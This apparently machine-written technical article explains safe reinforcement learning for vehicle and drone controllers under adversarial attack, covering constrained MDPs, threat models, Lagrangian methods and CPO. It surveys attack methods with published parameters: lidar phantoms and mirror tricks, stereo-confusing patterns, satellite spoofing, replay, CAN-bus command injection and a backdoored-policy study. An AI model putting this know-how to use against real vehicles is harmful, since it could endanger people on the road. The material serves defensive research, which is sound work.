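# Safe reinforcement learning under adversarial attacks on sensors and actuators

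## How a learned controller works and where attacks reach it

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Engineers have trained controllers for cars, drones and walking robots this way, mostly in simulation. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on how much harm the controller may do while it pursues a high score. A controller that stays within this limit in tests without attacks may exceed it under an adversarial attack, in which someone falsifies the sensor readings it depends on or alters the commands it sends to the motors and brakes.

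### A car that learns to follow

One small example can introduce most of the vocabulary. A car follows another and chooses its acceleration ten times a second. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019) built such a controller in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and trained and tested it on two thousand stretches of real driving from Shanghai.

The *state* s is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. Here it has three parts: the follower's speed v, the gap g to the car ahead, and the relative speed Δv, meaning the lead car's speed minus the follower's. The *action* a is the acceleration, which Zhu and colleagues kept between −3 and +3 metres per second squared, the range they found in their recordings. A simple model of motion then gives the state a tenth of a second later:

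$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,a_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t + 0.1\cdot\frac{\Delta v_t + \Delta v_{t+1}}{2}$$

The lead car's speed comes from outside the model. When the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, the problem is a Markov decision process.

The controller receives only an *observation* o, which is whatever the sensors deliver, and never the state s itself. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write this as o = h(s), where h stands for the sensing. With good radar on a clear day, o and s are nearly the same, and much theory ignores the difference. The difference matters here because a sensor attack works by making o differ from s.

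The *policy* π is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, and during training it typically gives a probability for each possible action, so that the learner keeps trying alternatives. The *reward* r is the score for a single step. Zhu and colleagues wanted the car to drive like a person, so their reward measured how much its speed differed from a human driver's in the same situation. Another designer might reward progress and subtract points for harsh braking.

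A single step's reward says little about whether an action was wise, since closing up on the car ahead looks fine until that car brakes. The learner therefore maximises the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away has about 0.2 per cent.

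The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected discounted return if the car starts in state s and follows policy π. A second function, Q^π(s, a), fixes the first action as well and follows π afterwards. Both obey a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This lets a learner improve its estimates after every tenth of a second, without waiting for the trip to end. A network that estimates either function is called a *critic*. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the same definitions for the general case, in which observations reveal only part of the state.

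### A limit that holds on average

A reward for progress and smooth driving contains no term for collisions. Safe reinforcement learning usually handles them with a second number, the *cost* c, which it keeps apart from the reward. In the example, c could be 1 for every step on which the gap is under five metres and 0 otherwise. The problem then becomes a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP:

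$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most d, the *cost limit*. The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve this problem, penalizes each unit of cost and increases the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit.

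The symbol 𝔼 is an average over many trips with different traffic and starting conditions, and this averaging matters for safety. Suppose there is no discounting and d is 1. One policy dips under five metres for a single step on every trip. Another keeps its distance on 99 trips, but on the hundredth it spends 100 steps, or ten seconds, almost touching the car in front. Both have an average cost of 1, so both satisfy the CMDP's constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as purely statistical, one that does not forbid individual violations.

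*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) distinguishes the average limit from two stricter ones, a hard limit at every time step and a chance constraint, which requires the whole trip to stay safe with at least some stated probability. The average limit can sometimes stand in for the chance constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this inequality. A policy with an expected 0.01 unsafe steps per trip therefore has at most a one per cent chance of an unsafe step on that trip. But the inequality counts every unsafe step in full, while a discounted cost gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step one minute into the drive adds only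 about 0.0024 to the discounted cost, so a discounted limit can look tight and still permit late crashes.

The average limit is still in use despite these distinctions. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) list it as a common approach in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but they extend their own training method to limits on collision probability because the two kinds of limit are not equivalent.

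Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, studied problems where unsafe policies can earn more reward than safe ones, as they can when driving faster and closer earns more reward. They proved that, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, the best permitted policy has an expected cost equal to the limit, d. Any attack that adds to this expected cost therefore puts the policy over the limit.

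### From the radar to the brakes

In a real vehicle the policy is one link in a loop:

sensors → state estimator → policy → safety filter → actuators → vehicle → sensors

Radar or lidar measures the gap, and wheel sensors measure the speed. The readings jitter, so a *state estimator* combines them over time into steadier estimates. The policy turns these estimates into an acceleration command. Some designs then add a *safety filter*, which changes the command as little as possible to keep the system in a safe region. A lower-level controller converts the command into throttle or brake signals, the car moves, and the sensors measure the new situation. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) groups the same chain into perception, planning and control.

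An attacker can alter an observation before it reaches the policy. The policy then receives a *false observation*, such as a gap of 30 metres when the true gap is 20. Liu and colleagues model this with a function ν that maps the true state s to a false one, usually with a bound on how far apart the two may be. The policy acts on ν(s) while the car moves from s, so it may choose an action suited to a gap of 30 metres. Feedback normally corrects mistakes, but it doesn't help here. If the policy aims to hold 30 metres and every reading is 10 metres too long, it will bring the car to a true gap of 20 metres and hold it there.

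A safety filter may not catch this. If it gets the gap from the same estimator as the policy, it will keep the car in the region that is safe for the false gap.

The second point of attack is between the policy and the actuators, where an attacker can use *command injection* to change the steering, throttle or brake command. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies this attack on drones with learned controllers. The policy receives unaltered inputs and produces an appropriate command, so input checks detect nothing wrong, and the attack shows only in how the vehicle moves. A filter placed before the point of alteration also misses the attack, because it checks the original command rather than the one the actuators receive.

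Feedback still works, at least partly, when an attack changes the actuator command. Suppose the policy commands zero acceleration and the car receives +1 metre per second squared. After three seconds the car is 3 metres per second too fast and 4.5 metres closer. The sensors measure both correctly, and the policy commands braking. With a range of ±3, it can cancel a constant error of +1, but not an attack that overwrites the command or shifts the error to undo each correction. How much feedback helps in practice has to be measured, and the drone results are not encouraging. When Salehi and Pattabiraman corrupted one of the drone's four commands, a learned controller with no added protection completed 40 per cent of its missions and crashed in 47 per cent.

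An automated car is open on both sides, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, point out: an adversary may disturb its camera or lidar input and may also manipulate its actuators. Research has been lopsided, though. Demontis and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the security of reinforcement learning in the control stage of a car, and four years later Salehi and Pattabiraman still found that most defences guard the policy's inputs. (Attackers can also plant objects in the road or corrupt the training data. Those are different problems, since the deployed car's sensors and commands may then be perfectly honest.)

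### Why an attack is not noise

Engineers have long built controllers to tolerate bad readings and worn parts, and it is tempting to treat an attack as more of the same. The state estimator shows why that fails. A common type, the Kalman filter, blends its own prediction with each new reading:

new estimate = (1 − K) × prediction + K × reading

K is a weight between 0 and 1. With K = 0.1, a steady true speed, and a filter that predicts no change, one stray reading that is 10 metres per second too high raises the estimate by 1 metre per second, and the error then fades. Random errors largely cancel because they point in both directions, but a false reading that stays 10 too high keeps pushing the estimate up. After ten readings the estimate is about 6.5 metres per second too high, and the error continues to climb towards the full 10.

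Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, simulated this for a car much like the one above, but with a conventional feedback rule instead of a learned policy. Under ordinary noise the filter worked and the car kept a safe distance. When they added a constant positive error to the reported speed, the gap widened at first, then shrank to almost nothing. The paper does not explain this reversal. In its formula the safe distance grows with the reported speed, so an overstated speed should make the car hang back. Whatever the explanation, the filter passed on a bad estimate, and a learned policy behind the same filter would receive the same one.

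Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, attribute faults to natural wear or physical abuse, whereas an adversary designs an attack to drive the system somewhere unintended while escaping detection. To tell the two apart, they propose estimating the unexplained push on the system and comparing its direction with the directions that faults and false commands can each produce. When those directions coincide, the test cannot distinguish a fault from an attack. This happens with the following car, because a sticking throttle and a false throttle command both affect only the acceleration.

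Fault detection can also miss coordinated attacks. According to *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016), classical methods typically deal with faults that occur independently of one another. In the car, the relative speed should match the rate at which the gap changes, so comparing the two reveals a radar fault that corrupts only one of them. An attacker who controls both signals can falsify them consistently and pass this check.

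The timing of an attack also matters. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an attacker who disturbs only a few steps in an episode, chosen to do the most damage to the total reward. In the car example, suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and the lead car brakes at 3 metres per second squared until it stops. If the follower brakes just as hard but one second late, the gap shrinks by 25 metres. Ten false readings, enough to hide the braking for that second, can therefore decide whether there is a crash. During steady cruising, the same ten readings might shrink the gap by a metre or two. Random noise would rarely produce ten errors that all hide the braking during that second, so a test that averages over random noise will hardly ever include this case.

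### Two fields that protected different things

A controller that must stay safe under attack needs ideas from both safe and robust reinforcement learning, which developed largely separately. Safe reinforcement learning built on the CMDP and assumed that sensor readings could be trusted. Liu and colleagues observed in 2022 that its methods stayed within their safety limits very well in noise-free simulation, but that nobody had studied them under adversarial disturbance. Schott and colleagues likewise treat safe reinforcement learning as a separate family of methods, suited to well-controlled environments whose uncertainties are known and easy to measure.

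Robust reinforcement learning assumes an adversary. In Xu and colleagues' formulation, the policy solves a max-min problem, maximising its return under the worst disturbance from an allowed set rather than its average return. But this protects reward, which can be the wrong quantity to protect in safety-critical tasks. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that is rewarded for reaching its goal as fast as possible but must not collide. A false observation that makes the car drive faster may increase both its reward and its risk of a crash. Fan and colleagues report that earlier attack studies found such cases, in which policies that met their safety limits in normal tests violated them under false observations, with no drop in reward to signal the problem.

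## Describing the attack to be withstood

No car can drive safely if an attacker can replace every sensor reading with any other, because the readings would then reveal nothing about the road. Designers therefore have to define the attacker's limits before they train or test a policy, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. This threat description states which signals the attacker can change, by how much, how often and for how long, and what the attacker knows about the policy. A safety result holds only for the threat description it assumes. For example, a policy that copes with a speed reading 2 metres per second too high may still brake hard if an attacker makes the sensors show a car that does not exist.

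### Access and knowledge

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) sorts attackers by access. An attacker with physical access can change objects near the car or interfere with its exposed sensors. Remote access covers radio signals and messages, and privileged access covers the car's software, stored data and model. The survey does not assume that one attacker has all three kinds of access. It also ranks sensors by the effort needed to attack them. A printed patch may be enough to attack a camera. Attacking lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, takes a calibrated laser, and attacking radar takes a programmable radio.

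The list of signals depends on the vehicle. Gupta and Passerone count eight to eleven outside cameras and no lidar on Tesla's cars, and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system.

Demontis and colleagues divide attackers into three grades by how much they know. A *white-box* attacker knows everything, including the training data and the learned policy. This is often unrealistic, but it gives designers a worst case to measure against. A *grey-box* attacker knows part of the system and may train a substitute policy, develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on the real one. A *black-box* attacker knows nothing about the policy. The attacker's information may also be delayed. If a controller acts ten times a second, an attacker who learns the car's state three seconds late is 30 decisions behind.

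Keeping the policy secret offers limited protection. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that the lidar and radar attacks mostly relied on white-box assumptions. But *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) built a large set of simulated lidar attacks for which the attacker needs only the sensor's publicly available scan pattern. These attacks create false cars by replaying recordings of real ones, which works without any knowledge of the network that will process them.

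The attacks described so far target a policy that is already trained. *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Jiang, Liu and Kong, studies an attacker who tampers with training so that the policy behaves normally until a trigger state appears and then violates its safety constraint.

### What attacks do to the signals

*Satellite-position spoofing* sends the receiver counterfeit signals, which change the car's reported position without moving the car. Small errors matter because the margin between a car and its lane markings is typically under a metre, according to *SLAMSpoof* (2025). Many vehicles also locate themselves by matching lidar scans against a map, but this method can be attacked too. *SLAMSpoof* disrupted the lidar positioning of a real robot as it travelled a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended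 the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where the many distinct features had often made earlier attacks fail.

Lidar attacks can also add or remove objects. In *ATLAS*, a phantom car consists of 100 to 1,000 false points, placed 15 to 20 metres ahead and within 3 metres to either side. The removal attack deletes 90 to 100 per cent of the points in a sector aimed at a real vehicle, though it fails in some frames, as the physical attack does. Each attack lasts 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds, and alternates with an equally long clean stretch. Of the nine object detectors tested, those that scored better on ordinary benchmarks tended to resist removal better but accept phantoms more readily. *ATLAS* traces this to the common practice of pasting recorded objects into new training scenes, which trains a detector to accept pasted cars. Accuracy in clean tests is therefore a poor guide to which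 detector to trust under attack.

An attacker doesn't need a laser to fool a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which flat mirrors redirected the lidar's own beams, adding phantom obstacles or concealing real ones.

*Misleading visual patterns* target cameras. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The car behind used stereo cameras, and its perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger automatic braking.

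The reason lies in how two cameras measure distance. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift d, in pixels, gives the distance Z:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. Suppose fB is 300 and the true shift is 10 pixels, so the object is 30 metres away. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 15 or 5 pixels matches the two images almost as well. The estimated distance can therefore jump to 20 or 60 metres, rather than vary slightly around 30.

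Not every striped surface has this effect. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 metres, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. The Florida group, which tested several sensors and algorithms, found that a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that such errors can occur without an attacker, for example at a striped fence. That is a good reason to include them in ordinary safety tests. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a pattern with the opposite aim, a camouflage texture that blends a vehicle into its background so that the driving system misses it.

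Some visual attacks work only at certain times. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches on traffic signs that are inconspicuous by day but cause misreadings at night, when headlights strike them. In another case, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h.

*False vehicle-to-vehicle messages* bypass the car's own sensors. A car ahead, or someone posing as one, can broadcast a wrong speed or report an obstacle that isn't there. Khan and colleagues list fabricated shared sensor data among the attacks that can make a vehicle misjudge obstacles. Demontis and colleagues note that a car's components communicate over shared wiring, the CAN buses. Through *injection on the in-vehicle network*, an attacker who can write to the right bus could change brake commands from the policy as well as sensor values sent to it.

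*Denial of service* removes data instead of falsifying it. In *Resilience Analysis of Deep Q-Learning Algorithms in Driving Simulations Against Cyberattacks*, Aikins, Jagtap and Gao describe it by how often it occurs and how long each interruption lasts. When they cut off all sensor data to a learned driving policy in the CARLA simulator, the car mostly stood still. When data was missing half the time, the car moved very slowly and often finished without a crash. A *replay attack*, which substitutes old recordings for current readings, was worse, because the car followed the recorded road and collided with things on the real one. A policy may therefore respond cautiously to missing data but not to false data that looks normal.

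### From a false reading to a crash

Most of these results do not show that an attack causes a collision. *ATLAS*, for instance, counts a phantom as successful when a detector draws a box that closely overlaps it, and does not simulate what the car does next. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones with this gap in mind. It rates each injected error by its precision (how well the attacker controls it), its continuity (whether it persists from frame to frame) and its intensity (whether it exceeds an ordinary fault). An error has to persist through sensor fusion, tracking and planning before it can affect how the vehicle moves.

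Their lidar example shows how these ratings help. A phantom directly in front of the car would cause hard braking, but phantoms within 5 metres remain difficult to create against modern sensors. A more distant phantom that moves and persists for many frames is more feasible. The tracking software classifies it as a vehicle, the prediction software predicts that it will enter the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict.

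Khan and colleagues found that most of their 48 studies used recorded data or simulation, and only a subset tested attacks physically. The threat should still be taken seriously, because the Florida and mirror experiments used real vehicles and sensors. Little is known about how often such attacks succeed in varied traffic and weather, so a threat description should treat published sizes and durations as plausible cases, without making claims about their frequency.

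### Perturbation sets and attack budgets

Formally, Zhang, Chen and colleagues require the false observation ν(s) to lie in a *perturbation set* B(s), which contains everything the attacker can produce when the true state is s. They allow any set, but Liu and colleagues follow the usual convention and take a ball of radius ε around the truth:

$$\nu(s) \in B(s), \qquad B(s) = \{\,s' : \lVert s' - s\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

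The norm, marked by p, determines how errors in different signals add up. With p = ∞, each signal may be wrong by up to ε. With p = 1, the errors may total at most ε. With p = 2, ε limits the straight-line distance between the true and altered observations. Since an observation mixes metres with metres per second, designers need to rescale the signals first, or the same ε will allow relatively larger errors in some signals than in others.

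Attacks on commands have a similar form. If the policy issues command a, the actuators receive a + η, where |η| stays below a chosen limit. An attacker who overwrites the command needs a different description, because what the actuators receive no longer depends on a.

A second limit concerns time. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, write the false observation at step t as

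$$\tilde{s}_t = s_t + x_t\,\delta_t, \qquad x_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_t x_t \le N$$

where δ is the error, x is 1 on attacked steps, and N is the *attack budget*, the most steps the attacker may touch.

The same budget of attacked steps allows different attack patterns. At ten steps a second, N = 32 permits one continuous 3.2-second attack, or one false reading per second for 32 seconds. A state estimator that gives each new reading a small weight would filter out much of the effect of the isolated false readings but little of the effect of the continuous attack. A description should therefore state the length of the longest continuous attack as well as the total number of attacked steps.

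Zhang, Chen and colleagues also assume that ν is fixed and depends only on the current state. Taken literally, this excludes replay, which depends on the past, and slow drift, which grows while the true state stays the same. The restriction matters little for a policy that reacts only to the current observation, because the attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process and some best attack within B(s) needs no memory. It matters more for a real car, whose estimator and tracker carry information from one step to the next. Designers can handle this by including the estimator's memory in the state.

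### A small error in a safe distance

A standard formula shows what a modest ε can do. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use it to set starting gaps in simulated motorway driving:

$$s_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + v_f\,\delta$$

The follower drives at speed v_f and the leader at speed v_l. Both can decelerate at rate a, and the follower reacts after a delay δ (unrelated to the observation error above). The first term is the difference between their braking distances, and the second is the distance the follower covers before it brakes.

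With v_f = 25 m/s, v_l = 20 m/s, a = 8 m/s² and δ = 0.3 s, the safe distance is 225/16 + 7.5, or 21.6 metres. If a false message or radar reading puts the leader's speed at 22 m/s, the formula gives 141/16 + 7.5, or 16.3 metres, which is about 5 metres too short. If the follower settles at that gap and the leader brakes fully, the cars collide about 2.3 seconds later, with the follower still 7.4 m/s (27 km/h) faster than the leader.

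The choice of norm changes the result considerably if the attacker can falsify both speeds. An ε of 2 m/s then permits these worst cases:

| Norm | Own speed reported | Leader's speed reported | Computed safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 23.0 m/s | 20.0 m/s | 15.0 m |
| p = 2 | 23.5 m/s | 21.3 m/s | 13.1 m |
| p = ∞ | 23.0 m/s | 22.0 m/s | 9.7 m |

Two papers could therefore both report safety at "ε = 2" and mean very different things.

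### What a small ball leaves out

A small ball around the true observation describes sensor drift, a slightly wrong speed and subtle changes to an image, but not a phantom car. Wei and colleagues' driving policy receives 26 numbers, made up of the car's own speed and heading and four numbers for each of six neighbouring vehicles. If the nearest car ahead is 100 metres away and a phantom appears at 18 metres, the distance entry drops by 82 metres in one step, and the speed and direction entries change too.

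Raising ε until the ball covers 82 metres would leave the policy hardly able to move. The policy would have to stay safe against every reading in the ball, including many that no known attack produces, such as wrong distances for all six neighbours at once.

Describing the phantom directly, including its motion, makes more sense. If the following car drives at 25 m/s, a phantom that stays 18 metres ahead appears to travel at the same speed. The formula then requires a gap of only 7.5 metres, so the car need not brake. For a phantom fixed to the road, which appears stationary, the formula requires 46.6 metres. *ATLAS* includes both kinds, and a description that gave only the number of false points would not distinguish them.

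| Attack | Change in the observation or command | Suitable description |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift in position or speed | A few numbers move slightly | Small ε-ball, perhaps with a limit on the rate of change |
| Phantom car | Distance and speed entries jump together | Allowed positions, motions and durations |
| Hidden car | A real vehicle disappears | Which objects can vanish, and for how long |
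| Stereo pattern | Distance jumps to another plausible match | A set of separate false distances |
| Replay | The whole observation comes from the past | Age and length of the recording |
| Denial of service | No new reading arrives | Frequency and duration of gaps |
| Command injection | The actuators receive another command | Bound on the added error, or a set of substituted values |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' definition can cover most of these, since B(s) may be any set. But once B(s) includes phantoms, two different states of the road can produce the same observation. A reading of a stationary car 18 metres ahead may come from a real car or from an empty lane, and a policy that has only this reading must respond to both in the same way. Braking endangers the traffic behind if the lane is empty, and driving on causes a crash if the car is real. More training cannot remove this ambiguity,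 but an earlier reading or a second sensor might, provided the attacker hasn't falsified that too.

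## Expressing safety as a reward or as a constraint

When a sensor reports a car that may not be there, a policy's learned response depends on how its designers scored crashes relative to needless stops. Designers can put penalties for unsafe events into the reward, or count those events separately and cap the total. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) lists a third family of methods, which block unsafe actions at run time. It also notes that penalties don't guarantee safety, because a trained agent that makes the best decisions it can may still choose an unsafe action.

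### Weighing a crash against a trip

Adding penalties or bonuses to steer what an agent learns is known as *reward shaping*. A shaped driving reward might score each step like this:

$$r_t = \Delta x_t - w_c\,\text{crash}_t - w_o\,\text{off}_t - w_h\,a_t^2$$

Δx is progress along the route, scored at one point per 10 metres. The crash and off-road terms equal 1 on a step when the car hits something or leaves the road, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages harsh acceleration and braking. If the route is one kilometre long and the car earns 20 points for arriving, as it does in the driving simulator MetaDrive, a clean trip is worth 120 points before discounting and the harshness term.

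With w_c = 20, a car that drives halfway and then crashes earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car earns 0. An agent that maximises this reward would choose driving over staying parked, even if it were certain to crash halfway. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found the same ordering in seven of the nine published driving rewards for which it could be calculated.

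Raising w_c to 200 reverses the ordering but still permits a lot of crashing. A crash halfway now scores −150, so driving beats parking as long as the car completes more than 1.25 trips for every crash. That is one crash every 1.75 kilometres. Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even point for the nine published rewards and compared it with human accident rates. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

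Raising the crash penalty enough to fix this can keep the car from learning to drive. For this reward to require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty w_c must be about 12 million. A half-trained car that crashes on one trip in a hundred would then lose about 120,000 points per trip on average, while a parked car would lose none. The learner may settle on parking permanently, because a parked car gains no driving experience. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

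A penalty that falls on the wrong steps can also produce a car that never moves. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a car with a human driver ready to take over. In one variant, each takeover incurred a fixed penalty of 1, and the trained car stayed at its starting point. They suspect that because people react late, the penalty can fall on an action that was already correcting the mistake. When they made the penalty grow with the difference between the car's action and the human's, the car completed 83 per cent of its test trips.

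The weights also interact. Stopping from 24 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes three seconds, or 30 steps. With w_h = 0.1, the emergency stop reduces the reward by 30 × 64 × 0.1 = 192 points. If w_c is 50, a crash reduces it by at most 170 points (50 for the crash and up to 120 in lost progress and arrival bonus), so the best policy under this reward hits the obstacle. This is easy to miss when the two weights are tuned separately. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists combining conflicting objectives among the main difficulties of designing driving rewards.

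### Turning a limit into a price

With a constraint, designers state how much cost they will accept and leave the weight to the training procedure. Write J_R(π) for a policy's expected discounted reward and J_C(π) for its expected discounted cost, which may not exceed d. The *Lagrangian method* combines them in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

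The multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from L for each unit of cost. The expression enforces the limit if we choose the policy that maximizes the minimum of L over λ ≥ 0. If a policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the cost is within d, L is lowest when the product is zero, which leaves L = J_R. The chosen policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the limit.

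A training algorithm approximates this contest by alternating two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy. Since λd is then a constant, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc.
2. Hold the policy fixed and move λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_C(π), so a step of size α gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

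With d = 2 and α = 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.3 if the policy's average cost is 5 and falls by 0.1 if it is 1. The algorithm estimates J_C from a batch of recent trips.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes little extra code but warns that the two steps can oscillate. The multiplier λ keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit d, so it is too high by the time the policy becomes safe. The policy then becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the cost climbs again. Better cost estimates do not fully solve the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with average cost c, the part of L that depends on λ is λ(d − c). This is linear in λ, so the value of λ that minimizes it jumps from one end of the allowed range to the other as c crosses d.

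Several methods smooth changes in the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating the safety constraint. The basic update responds only to the accumulated violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used a PID controller, which also responds to the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with one that adapts to changes during training, to avoid retuning it for each task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so a short gap between vehicles could be penalised more heavily on a motorway than in a car park. It adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise that network.

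### Fast a quarter of the time

A cost limit can do something that a fixed penalty cannot. Suppose a car can follow only two policies and the limit is d = 2.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score with a fixed penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 5 | 100 − 5λ |
| Slow | 80 | 1 | 80 − λ |

The two scores are equal at λ = 5. The fast policy scores higher under any smaller penalty but breaks the limit, while the slow policy scores higher under any larger one and leaves half the allowance unused. The constrained optimum mixes the two policies. If the car drives fast on a share p of its trips, its average cost is 5p + (1 − p), which reaches the limit of 2 when p = 0.25. Its average reward is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85.

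No fixed penalty makes this mixture score higher than all the others. At λ = 5 every mixture scores 75, including those that break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same difficulty and concludes that the standard Lagrangian method can also fail on such problems. In the driving example, each fast round raises λ by 3α and each slow round lowers it by α, so λ hovers around 5, with three slow rounds for every fast one. The average over training is exactly right, but the policy in place when training stops has a cost of either 5 or 1. The paper proposes making λ part of the state and updating it while the car drives, which reproduces the correct proportions. Neural policies assign probabilities to actions and may settle at a cost between 1 and 5, but engineers should still measure the cost of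 the final policy rather than rely on the average over training.

The mixture's average cost also equals the limit, as Liu and colleagues' proof predicts. Suppose an attack raises the cost of slow trips from 1 to 1.4. The mixture's average becomes 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1.4 = 2.3, which is over the limit, while a car that always drives slowly averages 1.4 and stays well within it. Training with a tighter limit of 1.5 would reduce fast trips to one in eight. The reward would fall from 85 to 82.5, and the average cost under the same attack would be 1.85. Designers can create a safety margin this way, but they have to estimate the attack's effect to know how large the margin should be.

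Because the limit holds only on average, one trip in four still has a cost of 5. Some methods apply the limit to each run instead. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes one by Sootla and colleagues, which adds the remaining allowance to the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance runs out. In the example, this leaves only slow trips and lowers the reward by five points. The method may not help against a sensor attack, because if the car counts its unsafe steps from falsified gaps, the count will also be wrong.

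### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method aims to meet the limit by the end of training but may exceed it along the way. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. This matters when a robot learns around people. CPO looks for the new policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions. The policy's predicted cost must be at most d, and its action probabilities may differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average. The second condition defines a *trust region*, which is needed because the predictions come from data collected with the current policy and become unreliable for policies that differ more from it.

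This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights. It computes a step, then shortens it until the estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. It also computes the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, from scratch at each update, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts the previous value.

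The theoretical version of the update comes with a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

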